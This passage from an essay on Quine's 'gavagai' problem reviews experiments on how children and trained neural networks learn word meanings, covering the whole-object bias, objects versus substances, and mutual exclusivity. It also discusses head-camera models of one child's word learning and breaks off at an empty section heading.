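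In *Countable Entities* (1990), Elizabeth Shipley and Barbara Shepperson showed preschool children a picture of five forks, one of which had broken in two, and asked, "How many forks are there?" An adult would say five. The children typically counted each half separately and said six. Children stop doing this by about age six.

The whole-object assumption predicts that "fork" should apply to whole forks and not to halves. Yet many of the children counted both halves of a fork, even when they recognised that the halves came from a single fork. Adults are more likely to include the pieces when asked to count the "things" in a picture than when asked to count the forks, but the children counted in the same way whatever the question was. In *Individuation of objects and events*, Wagner and Carey (2003) gave similar tasks to children aged three to five and to adults. They describe a strong bias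 towards counting whatever is separate in space and time, even when the description calls for a different count.

The whole-object assumption may therefore be partly a preference for separate physical pieces. Both pick out the same thing when a rabbit or fork is intact, because the whole is the only separate piece, but they differ once the object breaks. However, the fork experiment was a counting task, and children may habitually count every separate piece without believing that half a fork is a fork. A better test of the word's meaning would be to hold up one half and ask what it is.

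The children didn't count the handle and the prongs of an intact fork as two forks. An intact fork also counts as one on Quine's part manual, so this isn't evidence against the part reading. The manual doesn't match the children's count for the broken fork, because the halves belonged to the same fork, but the ordinary translation doesn't match it either. With either translation, we have to add that young children treat each separate piece as if it were a whole.

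Children eventually learn words for parts of things, such as "handle" and "ear". Adults can help by pointing to the part or explaining what it does, and knowing the name of the whole object also helps.

### Objects and substances

Quine also made a claim about child development that is easier to test. English has count nouns, which can follow "a" or a number, as in "two forks", and mass nouns such as "sand", which can't. As Barner and Snedeker (2006) explain, Quine thought that learning this grammar plays a fundamental role in teaching children to think of the world as containing separate, lasting objects. Before that, he thought, a child might use "mama", "red" and "water" in much the same way, for something that turns up here and there.

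If Quine was right, children who haven't learned the grammar should treat a new word for an object and a new word for a substance alike. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, tested this with two-year-olds in three experiments. In some trials, an experimenter named an unfamiliar solid object, such as a metal pipe fitting, with an invented word like "blicket". The child then saw an object of the same shape in a different material, and several small pieces of the original material, and had to say which was the blicket. In other trials, the experimenter named a substance, such as hair gel, arranged in a particular shape. The child then chose between a different substance in that shape and several small piles of the original one.

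The two-year-olds usually applied the word for a solid object to the thing with the same shape, and the word for a substance to the same substance, regardless of its shape or the number of piles. It made no difference whether they already used count and mass nouns correctly, or whether the experimenter's sentence gave a grammatical clue. When the experimenter didn't name anything, the children's choices followed a different pattern, so they weren't just picking whatever looked most similar when they heard a name.

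In *Possible names*, Bloom describes the procedure that Soja and colleagues propose. The child first checks whether the speaker could be talking about a solid object and, if so, concludes that the word refers to whole objects of that type. If the speaker could be talking about a non-solid substance, the child concludes that the word refers to portions of that substance.

The experiments are strong evidence against Quine's claim about grammar, but two-year-olds have already heard a lot of English. Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner therefore compared American and Japanese children in *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Early Word Meaning* (1997). Japanese grammar doesn't divide nouns for inanimate things into count and mass nouns, so Japanese children couldn't have learned the distinction from it. They tested adults and children aged two, two and a half and four on a version of the same task. The materials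 were substances (such as sand in an S shape), complex objects (such as a wooden whisk) and simple solid objects (such as a kidney-shaped lump of wax).

Even the youngest children in both the United States and Japan treated complex objects differently from substances. They applied the name of a whisk-like object to other things of the same shape, whatever the material. With simple objects, American children tended to go by shape, while Japanese children showed no clear preference for shape over material. The two groups also differed somewhat on the substances.

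Children therefore seem to draw some distinction between objects and substances without depending on grammar, but their language appears to affect where they draw it. A lump of wax could reasonably be either a thing or some stuff, and a language in which speakers must regularly choose between "a" and "some" may push children to decide. The children also grew up in different countries, so the differences could have some other cause.

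An experimenter can test whether a child takes a new word to mean "a lump" or "wax" by offering the same shape in another material. But the children's choices don't distinguish between "blicket" and "undetached blicket part". Another pipe fitting of the same shape has undetached parts of the right kind, and small pieces of metal do not, so a child with either reading would choose the fitting. The choices count against Quine's account of how children come to think about objects, but they don't affect the argument from translation.

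### The same thing again

Stages are harder to study than parts, because an experiment has to find out what a child thinks has happened to a thing over time. In an everyday example from Xu (2004), someone sees a dog in the park on Monday and a dog there on Tuesday, and has to decide whether it was one dog or two.

Fei Xu and Susan Carey devised a version of this problem for infants in *Infants' Metaphysics* (1996). A toy duck, for example, came out from one side of a screen and went back behind it. Then a ball came out from the other side and went back. Finally, the screen dropped to show either both toys or only one. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, so an infant who thinks there are two toys should look longer when there is only one.

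Twelve-month-olds reacted as if they expected two toys, but ten-month-olds did not. The ten-month-olds did expect two if they had first seen both toys at once, one on each side of the screen. They could therefore keep track of two hidden things, but they didn't seem to use the difference between a duck and a ball to work out that there were two.

Infants can use breaks in an object's path much earlier. Wilcox and Woods (2006), in *Shake, rattle, and one or two objects*, report that when something disappears behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap between them, very young infants expect to find two objects.

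Words may help with the harder task. In *The Role of Language in Acquiring Object Kind Concepts in Infancy* (2002), Xu found that nine-month-olds expected two toys if they heard a different name for each one as it appeared. Infants of this age know very little grammar, so this isn't the grammar-based process Quine described. The result does suggest that names can affect how many objects an infant thinks there are, in addition to the infant's sense of objects affecting how it understands names.

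By the age of three, children can use a name to follow one individual through changes. In *Children and Adults Represent Proper Names as Referring to Unique Individuals* (2001), Cristina Sorrentino introduced children to a toy animal with a name such as "Zavy". Sorrentino then moved the toy, removed its most distinctive feature, and put a similar toy with that feature in its old place. The children mostly said that the first toy was still Zavy. They took the name to refer to that particular toy, since a name based on location or appearance would have applied to the second one.

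These results can naturally be described as showing that children think about lasting objects and use words for them, but a Quinean can accept all the results and describe them differently. "Zavy" could apply to each stage of the first toy, as long as the stages all belong to one toy. An infant who expects a duck and a ball could be expecting two stages that don't belong to the same object. On either description, the infant has to keep track of which glimpses are of the same object, and the experiments measure that ability.

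The redescription is a more complicated account of how infants think, because it requires them to have the idea of a stage as well as the idea of an object. But Quine would not have accepted the other account's simplicity as an answer.

These experiments are more useful to someone who thinks an internal state's function helps fix what it represents. An infant who expects a toy to be behind a screen must have some state that tracks the toy while it is out of sight, as must a robot that can find a toy behind a box. Infants have this ability before they understand many words, so a child who learns "rabbit" can attach the word to a state that already works this way.

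### Where the preferences come from

Researchers disagree about why children interpret new words as they do. *Does the public know what researchers know?* groups the main theories by whether they emphasise the child's rules or biases, understanding of other people, or general abilities such as attention and memory. It adds that these theories are compatible, and that children may rely on different abilities at different ages.

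Infants track objects before they can talk, and they anticipate how liquids and other non-solid substances will behave (a finding discussed by Rips and Hespos, 2015). This evidence supports the idea that at least some of these preferences don't come from language. If infants already expect sand to pour and a cup to keep its shape, it isn't surprising that two-year-olds treat names for them differently. The preferences could still be learned, because even a five-month-old has had months of experience with cups and liquids.

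A simpler explanation is that children learn what to pay attention to. Smith, Colunga and Yoshida (2003) describe that children between about two and a half and three apply the name of a solid thing to other things of the same shape, and the name of a substance to things of the same material and colour. Many of the English nouns that children learn early are names for solid things that share a shape, such as cups and spoons, so a child could pick up this habit from the words themselves.

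Linda Smith and colleagues tested whether experience can teach children to generalize names by shape in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002). They gave 17-month-olds several weeks of practice with made-up categories whose members all had the same shape. Afterwards, these children applied new names to objects of the same shape, at an age when most children don't yet do so. They had also learned more object names at home than children without the practice. Experience can therefore produce a preference for shape, though this doesn't show that it normally does.

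Smith, Jones and Landau found another sign that attention plays a large part. They showed adults and children objects with parts attached to a base, and demonstrated what either the base or the parts could do. Adults used this to decide which other objects had the same name. Children used it to judge which objects were similar, but not which had the same name. Their naming changed only when the base or the parts became more noticeable. The children seemed to be following what stood out, with little thought about what kind of thing the object was.

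*Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992) accepts that by the age of three, children apply a count noun for an object by shape and an adjective by properties such as colour. The dispute is over whether shape matters to children in its own right or, as the paper argues, is their evidence about what kind of object something is. Both explanations predict the same choice in most of these tasks, because things of the same kind usually have the same shape.

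Samuelson and McMurray argue that general processes can explain much of what once looked like special knowledge about words. Children look at new things and at things in their parents' hands, and parents often name whatever a child is already looking at. Children can also choose the right object without learning its name. Two-year-olds are very good at choosing an unfamiliar object when they hear an unfamiliar word, but five minutes later they may do no better than chance on the same words.

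Children may also work out what a parent has in mind by watching the parent's hands and eyes. Gleitman and Trueswell describe an experiment by Dare Baldwin with infants aged 16 to 19 months. The infants connected a new word with the object they were looking at only if the adult was looking at it too. If children just linked words to whatever they saw at the time, it wouldn't have mattered where the adult was looking. But infants may have learned only that words tend to go with what adults look at, without any idea of what an adult intends.

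Where these preferences come from affects what we should expect of a trained model. If children learn to apply new words by shape from the words and objects around them, a network might learn this too from enough captioned photographs. A preference for things that stay together as they move would be harder to learn from still images. Captions also don't come with a speaker's gaze or pointing, so a model that learns only from captions misses whatever children get from those cues.

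By following a speaker's gaze, a child can learn that "rabbit" refers to the rabbit and not the grass. But gaze, like pointing, can't show whether the word refers to the whole rabbit, its parts, or its current stage. If the child takes "rabbit" to mean whatever the speaker means by it, the child's word refers to whichever of these the speaker's word does.

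## Mutual exclusivity in children and in trained models

A child who already knows some words can use them to interpret a new one. If a toy car and an odd-looking gadget are on the table and someone asks for "the dax", most children will hand over the gadget. Psychologists call this mutual exclusivity. The learner tends to give each object one name, so a new word goes to an object without one. This could help with Quine's problem because it links the meaning of one word to the meanings of others. In the calculations where scenes left "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" exactly tied, the learner considered only one word.

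### New words for objects and for parts

*Children's Use of Mutual Exclusivity to Constrain the Meanings of Words* (1988), by Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel, reports six studies of children aged about three and four. In the first study, children saw pairs of objects, one familiar, such as a cup, and one they had no name for. When an experimenter asked which object an invented word named, the children chose the unfamiliar one about 80 per cent of the time. When the experimenter asked other children just to pick an object, they showed no clear preference, so an interest in new things doesn't explain the result alone.

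Children can't use this strategy when they see only one object and already know its name. Markman and Wachtel tested this case by showing children a picture of a single object with a noticeable part and teaching them a new word. The word was "boom" (the long arm) for a fire truck and "trachea" for a lung. The experimenter asked whether the word meant the whole object or just the part. Children chose the part a little under 60 per cent of the time when the object was familiar, but about 20 per cent when it wasn't.

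Familiar and unfamiliar objects differ in more than whether children know their names, so another study used only unfamiliar objects and first taught some of the children what the objects were called. A child who had just learned "lung" was much more likely to take "trachea" as the name of a part. In the remaining studies, knowing an object's name also made children more likely to take a new word, such as "pewter", as the name of its material.

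Mutual exclusivity therefore seems to work against the whole-object assumption. But it is only a preference, since the children still chose the whole object about four times in ten when the object was familiar. The question also gave them just two options, so we can't tell whether they would have thought of the part by themselves.

### When the bias appears

Halberda (2003), in *The development of a word-learning strategy*, tested 37 infants aged 14 to 18 months. Each infant saw a car on one screen and a phototube, an electronic component, on another. A recorded voice then told them to look at the "dax", and Halberda measured how much their looking changed after the word.

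The 17-month-olds looked more at the phototube, and the 16-month-olds showed no reliable change. The 14-month-olds instead looked more at the car, from the first trial. Eleven other infants of about that age who heard "Look at that", with no name, didn't shift their looking towards the car, so the new word must have caused the shift. All three age groups looked at the right object when they heard "cup", "ball" or "car". Infants therefore seem to learn their first words without mutual exclusivity. Each group had only 10 to 16 infants, so the ages at which the behaviour changes are approximate.

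Children's use of mutual exclusivity also varies with the number of languages they are learning. In *Monolingual, Bilingual, Trilingual* (2009), Krista Byers-Heinlein and Janet Werker compared infants aged 17 to 18 months who were learning one, two or three languages. When they heard a new word, the monolingual infants clearly preferred the new object, the bilingual infants showed a marginal preference, and the trilingual infants showed none. The number of languages predicted the result, but vocabulary size did not.

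### Why children do it

One explanation is that children follow a rule about words, such as "every object has one name" or "no two words mean the same". Another is that they reason about the speaker, who would have said "car" to ask for the car. Halberda points out that both explanations involve the same process of elimination: "dax" means either the car or the gadget, it doesn't mean the car, so it means the gadget. A third proposal is that children simply link new words to new things, without ever considering the car.

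Eye movements give some support to elimination. Preschoolers and adults tend to look at the familiar object first, as if to rule it out, and then move on to the new one. The 14-month-olds may have started to check the car and got stuck there. If they had instead been matching new words to new things, they should have kept looking back and forth when they couldn't decide. But Halberda also describes the possibility that hearing any name draws infants' attention to an object whose name they know. In that case, infants who saw the car and the phototube and heard "ball" should also look at the car.

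Mutual exclusivity could also be a by-product of learning. Once a child strongly links a car to the word "car", it might be harder to link the car to a new word, even if the child isn't following any rule. This tendency should be weaker in children who often hear two names for the same thing, so it fits the results from multilingual infants better than a rule that develops at a certain age.

The multilingual results don't rule out that children reason about the speaker, though. A bilingual child who hears "dax" might wonder if it is the other language's word for "car". Kalashnikova, Mattock and Monaghan found that children who heard the speakers only in recordings didn't accept two names for one object. They conclude that relaxing mutual exclusivity depends on a developing ability to use conversational context. Children may well learn from experience how far to trust the bias, and also use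 what they know about the speaker to decide when to set it aside.

### Networks that learn the opposite

If mutual exclusivity is a by-product of learning, a neural network might develop it without anyone building it in. Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, tested this with 100 made-up words, each paired with its own object. They trained networks on 90 of the pairs, then gave them one of the ten remaining words. The training didn't show which object that word belonged to, but a good learner would choose one of the ten unused objects because the other 90 already had words.

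Gandhi and Lake added up the probability that each network gave to the ten unused objects. The total would be 1 for an ideal learner and about 0.1 for an untrained network that treated all the objects alike. In almost all of the more than 400 models they tried, the total fell during training, often nearly to zero. Training on thousands of one-to-one pairs didn't help.

The training score explains why. As with CLIP, the penalty for each example is −log *P*(right answer). Here the network works out the probabilities from a number $z_o$ that it gives each object *o*:

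$$P(o \mid \text{word}) = \frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{z_{o'}}}$$

An unused object *u* is never the right answer during training, so its score $z_u$ appears only in the sum in the denominator. Raising $z_u$ always increases the penalty, at a rate equal to *P*(*u*), the probability the network gives that object. Every training example therefore lowers the scores of the unused objects. By the time a new word appears, the network has learned to treat these objects as wrong answers.

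This habit is a poor fit for a learner that keeps meeting new things. In a simulation with photographs from the large ImageNet collection, some classes appeared much more often than others. After about 9,000 images, a network gave less than 5 per cent probability to classes it hadn't yet seen, but more than 5 per cent of the images still came from new classes until it had seen about 112,000. Networks can learn mutual exclusivity if trained on it directly, but Gandhi and Lake found no sign of it arising from ordinary training.

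### Competition between words

In Gandhi and Lake's networks, objects competed for each word, because raising the probability of one object lowered the probabilities of the others, but words did not compete for each object. Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda (2020), in *Deep daxes*, varied the type of competition. They trained networks to give matching words and objects similar vectors. One version of the training pushed a word's vector away from those of the wrong objects, another pushed an object's vector away from those of the wrong words, and a third did both.

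They also varied how the network chose an object. The simpler method picked the object whose vector was most similar to the word's vector. The other also took into account the other words a speaker could have used. Suppose "dax" has a similarity of 0.3 to both a book and a strange object, so the simpler method produces a tie. If "book" has a similarity of 0.9 to the book and 0.1 to the strange object, "dax" accounts for a quarter of the book's total similarity to the two words (0.3 out of 1.2) but three quarters of the strange object's (0.3 out of 0.4). The second method therefore picks the strange object.

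The networks learned either from transcripts of parents' speech with a list of the objects present, or from captioned photographs. Gulordava and colleagues left every pairing of a dog with a word for a dog out of the photograph data, then tested the networks on dogs. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each network chose the new object.

| During training | Transcripts, by similarity | Transcripts, by alternatives | Photographs, by similarity | Photographs, by alternatives |
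|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects compete for each word | 37 | 80 | 44 | 59 |
| Words compete for each object | 67 | 78 | 54 | 54 |
| Both | 87 | 90 | 80 | 79 |
| Random choice | 33 | 33 | 45 | 45 |

When only objects competed and the network chose by similarity, it did about as well as guessing. Competition between words, either in training or when the network made its choice, was enough to produce mutual exclusivity with the transcripts. Competition between words helped less with the photographs, where the network also had to learn to tell many similar-looking objects apart. Competition between objects helped it do that.

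These networks had an advantage over a child hearing "dax" for the first time. During training, Gulordava and colleagues used the new words and objects as examples of wrong matches, so a network could learn before the test that "dax" didn't go with books.

### Models that hear words

In *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias*, Nortje, Oneață and colleagues (2024) removed this advantage by using recorded speech. A network that learns from written words has no useful vector for a word it has never seen, but a network that learns from sound can process a new word the same way as a familiar one. They trained a model on spoken words and photographs for 13 kinds of thing, such as elephants and clocks. They then tested it on 20 other kinds, such as guitars, which they hadn't used in training, even as wrong matches.

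When the model heard the new word "guitar" and had to choose between an elephant and a guitar, it chose the guitar more often than chance. Across all the new words, four versions of the model chose the new object 56 to 60 per cent of the time. With a training penalty like CLIP's, in which words compete for each image and images compete for each word, the model chose the new object 64 per cent of the time.

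Further tests ruled out some simpler explanations. Given two new objects, the models chose at random, so they hadn't learned the new words from the backgrounds of the training photographs. One version did very slightly better than chance, possibly because it had learned some of them this way. Given the word "ball" with an elephant and a guitar, the models still tended to choose the guitar. Given a familiar word, they chose the familiar object 70 to 87 per cent of the time, so they weren't always choosing whatever was new.

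Nortje and colleagues attribute the bias to how training arranges the vectors. Training pulls matching words and images together and spreads the familiar kinds far apart. New words and new images mostly end up in the space between those kinds, closer to each other than to anything familiar. The model can therefore match a new word to a new image without inferring that the familiar object already has a name. The bias can disappear or reverse when a new word sounds like a familiar one. In one set of trials, the model was given the new word "bus" with images of a bus and a familiar object, a boat, and it chose the boat 91 per cent of the time.

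*The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (Oneață, Nortje and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with a stronger model, tested the effect of learning two languages. Models trained on English, French or Dutch alone chose the new object 66 to 68 per cent of the time. Adding a second language lowered the score by 0.5 to 3.8 percentage points in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, adding Dutch raised the score on French words from 67.6 to 69.4 per cent. The standard errors were one or two points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

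Results from bilingual children are also inconsistent, and Oneață and colleagues note that they vary with age, vocabulary and the type of test. They suggest that the models' bias weakens because training on a second language brings the representations of familiar images closer together, which makes new images easier to confuse with them. It isn't clear that anything similar happens in children.

### Large vision-language models

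Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, tried something closer to the original task on general vision-language models. They made pictures of rooms containing familiar toys and 64 specially designed objects, then asked questions such as "Where is the dax?" The models answered by marking part of the picture. The score counted only pictures in which a model had correctly found the familiar objects, and compared how often it then applied the new word to a new object (*n*) or to a familiar one (*k*):

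$$\text{score} = \frac{n-k}{n+k}$$

When the picture showed one familiar and one new object, the best model, CogVLM, scored 0.47, meaning about 74 per cent of its choices between the two were correct. The other five models in this comparison scored between −0.11 and 0.26. Adding a second familiar object lowered CogVLM's score to 0.05 and the others' scores to between −0.68 and −0.29.

Much of the decline that Thai and colleagues describe as sharp comes from the scoring. A model that chose at random would score 0 with one familiar object and −0.33 with two, because it would then choose a familiar object two thirds of the time. The average score fell by 0.46, compared with the fall of 0.33 that random choice would produce. In pictures with two familiar objects, CogVLM still did clearly better than chance, choosing the new object about 52 per cent of the time when guessing would give 33 per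 cent.

Google's Gemini 2.0 failed to mark anything nearly 90 per cent of the time, so its score comes from the few answers it gave. Declining to point out a "dax" could be sensible for a model trained not to make things up. Listing the objects' names in the question improved every model's score, perhaps because this made it clear that the dax was neither the dog nor the cat. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show how well the much more capable models of late 2026 would do.

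### Models that only read

In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) asked whether the mutual exclusivity bias could come from language alone. Cacioli trained 45 small language models on about four million words of speech to children, then gave them short passages that mentioned two objects, such as a ball and a cup. Some passages included the sentence "that is a ball" before ending with "this is a". If the models had learned to give the second object a different name, the extra sentence should have made "ball" less likely as the next word.

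It made "ball" more likely in 85 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the models' size and how long they had trained. The effect was weaker in models that predicted ordinary speech better, but it never reversed. Models could reasonably learn this from how parents talk. When a parent used one of the test nouns, it appeared again within the next three sentences 36 per cent of the time on average, while only 0.06 per cent of sentences contained two or more test nouns.

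Some of the models' answers to invented words looked like mutual exclusivity, but the pattern became stronger when Cacioli removed the familiar object from the passage. With nothing familiar to rule out, the models couldn't have been using elimination. They were favouring invented words because another invented word had just appeared.

Cacioli suggests that a model may need objects to attach words to before it can develop the bias. Such objects aren't enough, because Gandhi and Lake's networks had them and learned the opposite. Across the experiments, the bias seems to depend on whether words compete for the same object and whether the model can give a new word a useful vector. The tasks also differ, because predicting the next word in a passage about a ball depends on what people usually talk about next, which a child choosing between two toys doesn't have to predict.

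### Which rivals the bias can exclude

Mutual exclusivity is most useful when the competing meanings are things that can appear separately. A child who already knows "grass" can rule out grass as the meaning of "rabbit" on first hearing the word, without needing to see a rabbit where there is no grass.

Mutual exclusivity also gives some evidence against interpreting "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part". If "gavagai" applied to every undetached part of a rabbit, it would apply to the paw, so the paw would already have a name. A learner who expects each thing to have only one name should be surprised to find a separate word for paws. If "gavagai" applies only to whole rabbits, the paw has no name yet, and the learner would expect a new word for it.

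Suppose a learner starts with even odds on whether "rabbit" means whole rabbits or rabbit parts, and thinks a language is five times less likely to have a separate word for a part if "rabbit" already covers it. Learning "paw" makes the odds 5 to 1 in favour of whole rabbits. Learning "ear" makes them 25 to 1, and "tail" 125 to 1, if each word counts as separate evidence. Every scene with a rabbit also contained its parts, so the change in odds comes from the learner's expectation that names tend not to overlap. A learner who expected names to overlap freely would stay at even odds.

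Markman and Wachtel's results suggest that children do have such an expectation. Knowing the name "fire truck" made children more likely to apply a new word to the boom. If they had thought "fire truck" applied to each of the truck's parts, the boom would already have had a name, and knowing that name should have made them less likely to apply the new word to the boom.

A defender of the part reading could answer in two ways. The first is that "paw" is a narrower word for something that already has a broader name. Children eventually learn such words, as Gandhi and Lake point out, since a Dalmatian is also a dog and a mammal. But this answer requires children to make an exception to mutual exclusivity for every part they learn to name. The second answer is the same as the reply to Fodor's argument about ears, that what counts as a rabbit changes with the topic, so nothing counts as one while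 people are talking about paws. This makes the meaning of "rabbit" more complicated.

The stage reading avoids this difficulty. If "rabbit" applies to rabbit stages, "paw" to paw stages and "dog" to dog stages, the paw still has no name until the child learns "paw", because a stage of a paw isn't a stage of a rabbit. No stage is both a rabbit stage and a dog stage. So the child can eliminate the same candidates as before and will make the same choices.

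The same is true of any proxy function, because it swaps objects one for one. If *A* and *B* are the sets of things that two words apply to, and *f* is the function, then

$$f[A] \cap f[B] = f[A \cap B]$$

Anything in both of the new sets is the proxy of something in *A* and of something in *B*. Since *f* never gives two objects the same proxy, these are a single object that was in both *A* and *B*. Two words therefore overlap after the swap only if they overlapped before it, and each proxy has exactly as many names as its object had. For the same reason, mutual exclusivity does not rule out the reading on which "rabbit" applies to rabbit surfaces.

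None of these experiments tested whether a trained model's word "rabbit" excludes rabbit parts, because the models always chose between separate objects. A more informative experiment would adapt the study in which Markman and Wachtel first taught children the names of unfamiliar objects. Researchers could teach a model the name of an unfamiliar object, then a second word for the same picture, and test whether it applied the second word to a part of the object. If it did, that would be some evidence against the part reading for that model, but the model could do so just as easily if its words applied to stages.

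### When one thing deserves two names

Mutual exclusivity works badly for overlapping categories. A child who refused to call a Dalmatian a dog because it already had a name would have to give up the bias to learn ordinary English. Gandhi and Lake argue that a good learner would adjust the strength of the bias to the data and use it only where names tend to be exclusive.

Contrastive training can push a model to treat overlapping labels as mutually exclusive. Suppose one photograph in a batch has the caption "a dog" and another has the caption "a Dalmatian". Training treats the second caption as a wrong match for the first photograph, even if the dog in it is a Dalmatian. The model will usually learn that the labels overlap, but it has to do so from other photographs of Dalmatians, some captioned "a dog" and others "a Dalmatian".

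Words for judging behavior often overlap. Someone who praises a friend's dull speech to cheer them up is being both kind and dishonest. A learner with a strong exclusivity bias who had heard people call such praise kind might conclude that it couldn't also be dishonest, and take "dishonest" to mean something like "lying for selfish reasons". Most of the lies people complain about would fit that meaning, so the mistake might go unnoticed until the learner had to judge a well-meant lie.

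## Tests of models trained on images and words

Vong and colleagues tested how much a network could learn about words with very little built-in help. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months, covering only about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours over that period. The video gave them 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. They trained the network to match each utterance with what the camera recorded at about that time, using a contrastive score like CLIP's.

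Vong and colleagues adapted the four-picture test from one that psychologists use with toddlers. In each trial, the network received a word such as "car" and chose, from four frames, the one whose vector was most similar to the word's. It scored 61.6 per cent over 100 trials for each of the 22 categories, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Vong and colleagues also trained a version on the same frames and utterances after shuffling them, so that words no longer went with their own scenes. This version scored 26.7 per cent, so the network's success depended on which words and scenes occurred together. CLIP, which was trained on far more data, scored only 66.7 per cent on the same frames.

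The network did much worse with photographs of single objects on a white background. It chose correctly 34.7 per cent of the time across 64 categories, again with 25 per cent expected by chance, and scored above 50 per cent on only 16 of them. CLIP scored 99.4 per cent. The missing surroundings may explain part of the network's drop, since a network that had linked "ball" to the carpet under the ball should fail when the carpet is gone. Two other differences could also have contributed. The photographs looked nothing like the child's video, and a few of the words, such as "kayak" and "pizza", had occurred only three times in training.

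Vong and colleagues also mapped which regions of a frame contributed most to a match. The strongest regions followed the object around the frame for "ball" and "car", but sometimes fell elsewhere for "cat" and "paper". These maps are only illustrations, since the researchers picked the frames by hand.

### Why "hand" went wrong

The network linked "hand" to sand because people mostly said the word during sand play, although hands must have been in view at many other times.

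An invented example shows why training would favour sand. Suppose 500 of 1,000 frames show a hand and 50 show sand. Someone says "hand" in 20 frames, all of which show a hand and 16 of which also show sand. The word is then said in 4 per cent of the frames that show a hand (20 of 500) but 32 per cent of those that show sand (16 of 50). Contrastive training would penalise a vector that tracked hands for being close to 480 frames paired with other utterances, but would penalise one that tracked sand for being close to only 34.

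The vectors for "hand" and "sand" ended up close together. Vong and colleagues explain that when people use two words around the same thing, the training score improves if both words' vectors are near the vectors for images of it. The existing link between "sand" and sand therefore did not keep "hand" away.

Data can separate hands from sand as candidates for what "hand" refers to, because a hand can rest on a carpet and a beach can be empty. The most useful extra data would be scenes without sand in which people say "hand". If the invented recordings included another 80 uses of "hand" at bath time and at meals, a vector that tracked sand would miss 84 of the 100 uses. More scenes of sand in which people talk about something else would also help. Doubling every number in the example would not help, because the percentages would stay the same.

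This may partly explain why extra recordings of the same child have helped so little. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) automatically transcribed the rest of that child's videos, which gave them about three and a half times as much training data. The score on the 22 categories rose from 56.9 to 63.2 per cent. They point out that the new videos show much the same scenes and conversations as the old ones.

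They also note that CLIP did poorly on "hand", so some of the difficulty may lie in the test. A frame that counts as a picture of a ball could easily have the child's hand in it. Vong and colleagues had made a stricter version of the test to deal with such overlaps, with 15 categories that exclude one another and don't include sand. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) retrained the network and ran this version for *Objects Before Words*. Even with no pictures of sand to mislead it, the network got "hand" right only 23 per cent of the time, so it seems to have learned almost nothing useful about hands.

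### How often the named thing is in view

A child or a network can learn from a scene only if the scene relates to what people are talking about. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, estimated how often that happens. They took 325 hours of head-camera video from 19 children in English-speaking American homes and used CLIP to compare each utterance with the frames recorded during it. About 12.6 per cent of utterances matched what was in view closely enough to count as "highly aligned". The figure was around 16 per cent in some families and closer to 8 per cent in others.

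To check the measure, the researchers asked 80 adults to pick either the frame that went with an utterance or the utterance that went with a frame. People were more often right about the pairs that CLIP scored highly. But a high score doesn't always mean that the named thing is there. "Should I get you a fork?" scored fairly well in a kitchen with no fork in sight. CLIP learned from words and scenes that occur together, so it is prone to the same kind of error as the network that confused hands with sand. The estimate could also be too low, because CLIP was applied only to the centre of each frame and only while someone was speaking.

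Differences between homes affected the results when Vong and Lake trained separate networks on three children's recordings and tested each on 41 categories. The best networks for two of the children scored 51 and 49 per cent, and the best for the third scored 43 per cent. That child's parents often talked to each other about things the camera couldn't see.

Silva and colleagues tried to make better use of the scenes by adding a preference for objects. In their system, BabyMind, a separate program outlines possible objects in several frames recorded around the same utterance. The system links outlines that look alike from frame to frame, then matches the utterance with the linked object that fits best. If someone says "ball" a second before the ball rolls into view, the system can still connect the word with the ball.

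The average score on the 15 categories rose from 70.2 to 72.8 per cent. The changes for individual words were larger.

| Word | Original network | BabyMind |
|---|---|---|
| hand | 23 | 31 |
| foot | 26 | 39 |
| basket | 29 | 42 |
| car | 94 | 95 |
| ball | 86 | 75 |

These figures come from one training run of each system, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Silva and colleagues suggest that outlining helps with things that are small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter, but that faulty outlines can interfere with words the network already handles well.

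BabyMind got its idea of an object from the outlining program, which hadn't learned it from this child's recordings. The improvement suggests that a learner with some sense of objects can learn more from the same words and scenes, but it doesn't show that a learner could acquire that sense from them.

Children also see each moment once and in order, whereas Vong and colleagues' network went through shuffled recordings many times. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that a model can learn which words go with which things in a single pass through the recordings in their original order.

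### What a choice of four pictures can test

The wrong pictures in these tests come from other categories, such as a crib or a cat when the word is "car". A network whose vector for "car" tracked wheels would choose the right picture whenever the wheels were showing, so it could score as well as one that tracked cars.

Better pictures would catch it. The table gives three readings of "car" and whether the word applies to anything in each picture.

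| Picture | Cars | Wheels | Undetached car parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car on a road | yes | yes | yes |
| A loose wheel | no | yes | no |
| A car on blocks with its wheels removed | yes | no | yes |
| A cat on a chair | no | no | no |

Testing the network on pictures of the loose wheel and the car on blocks could show whether it tracked cars or wheels. But the columns for cars and for undetached car parts would be identical whatever rows were added, so no choice of pictures could show which of those two it tracked.

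People sometimes confuse Quine's problem with errors that more photographs could help correct. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis 2024) compares image-recognition systems to Quine's linguist and describes one that identified wolves by snow, because every wolf in its training photographs was standing in snow. Another system drew an arm whenever someone asked it for a dumbbell. Both errors matter in practice, but neither is a case of Quine's problem, because a photograph of a wolf in a green field would expose the first and a photograph of a dumbbell on the floor would help to correct the second.

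The original network's two worst words in the 15-category test were "hand" and "foot", which are both words for parts. This might be because parts are harder to learn than wholes, or just because hands and feet were small and often at the edge of the frame, and we can't tell which from this test. It compared feet with balls and cribs, never with a leg or a whole person, so even a perfect score for "foot" wouldn't have shown that the network distinguished a foot from the person it belonged to.

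### New names for altered objects

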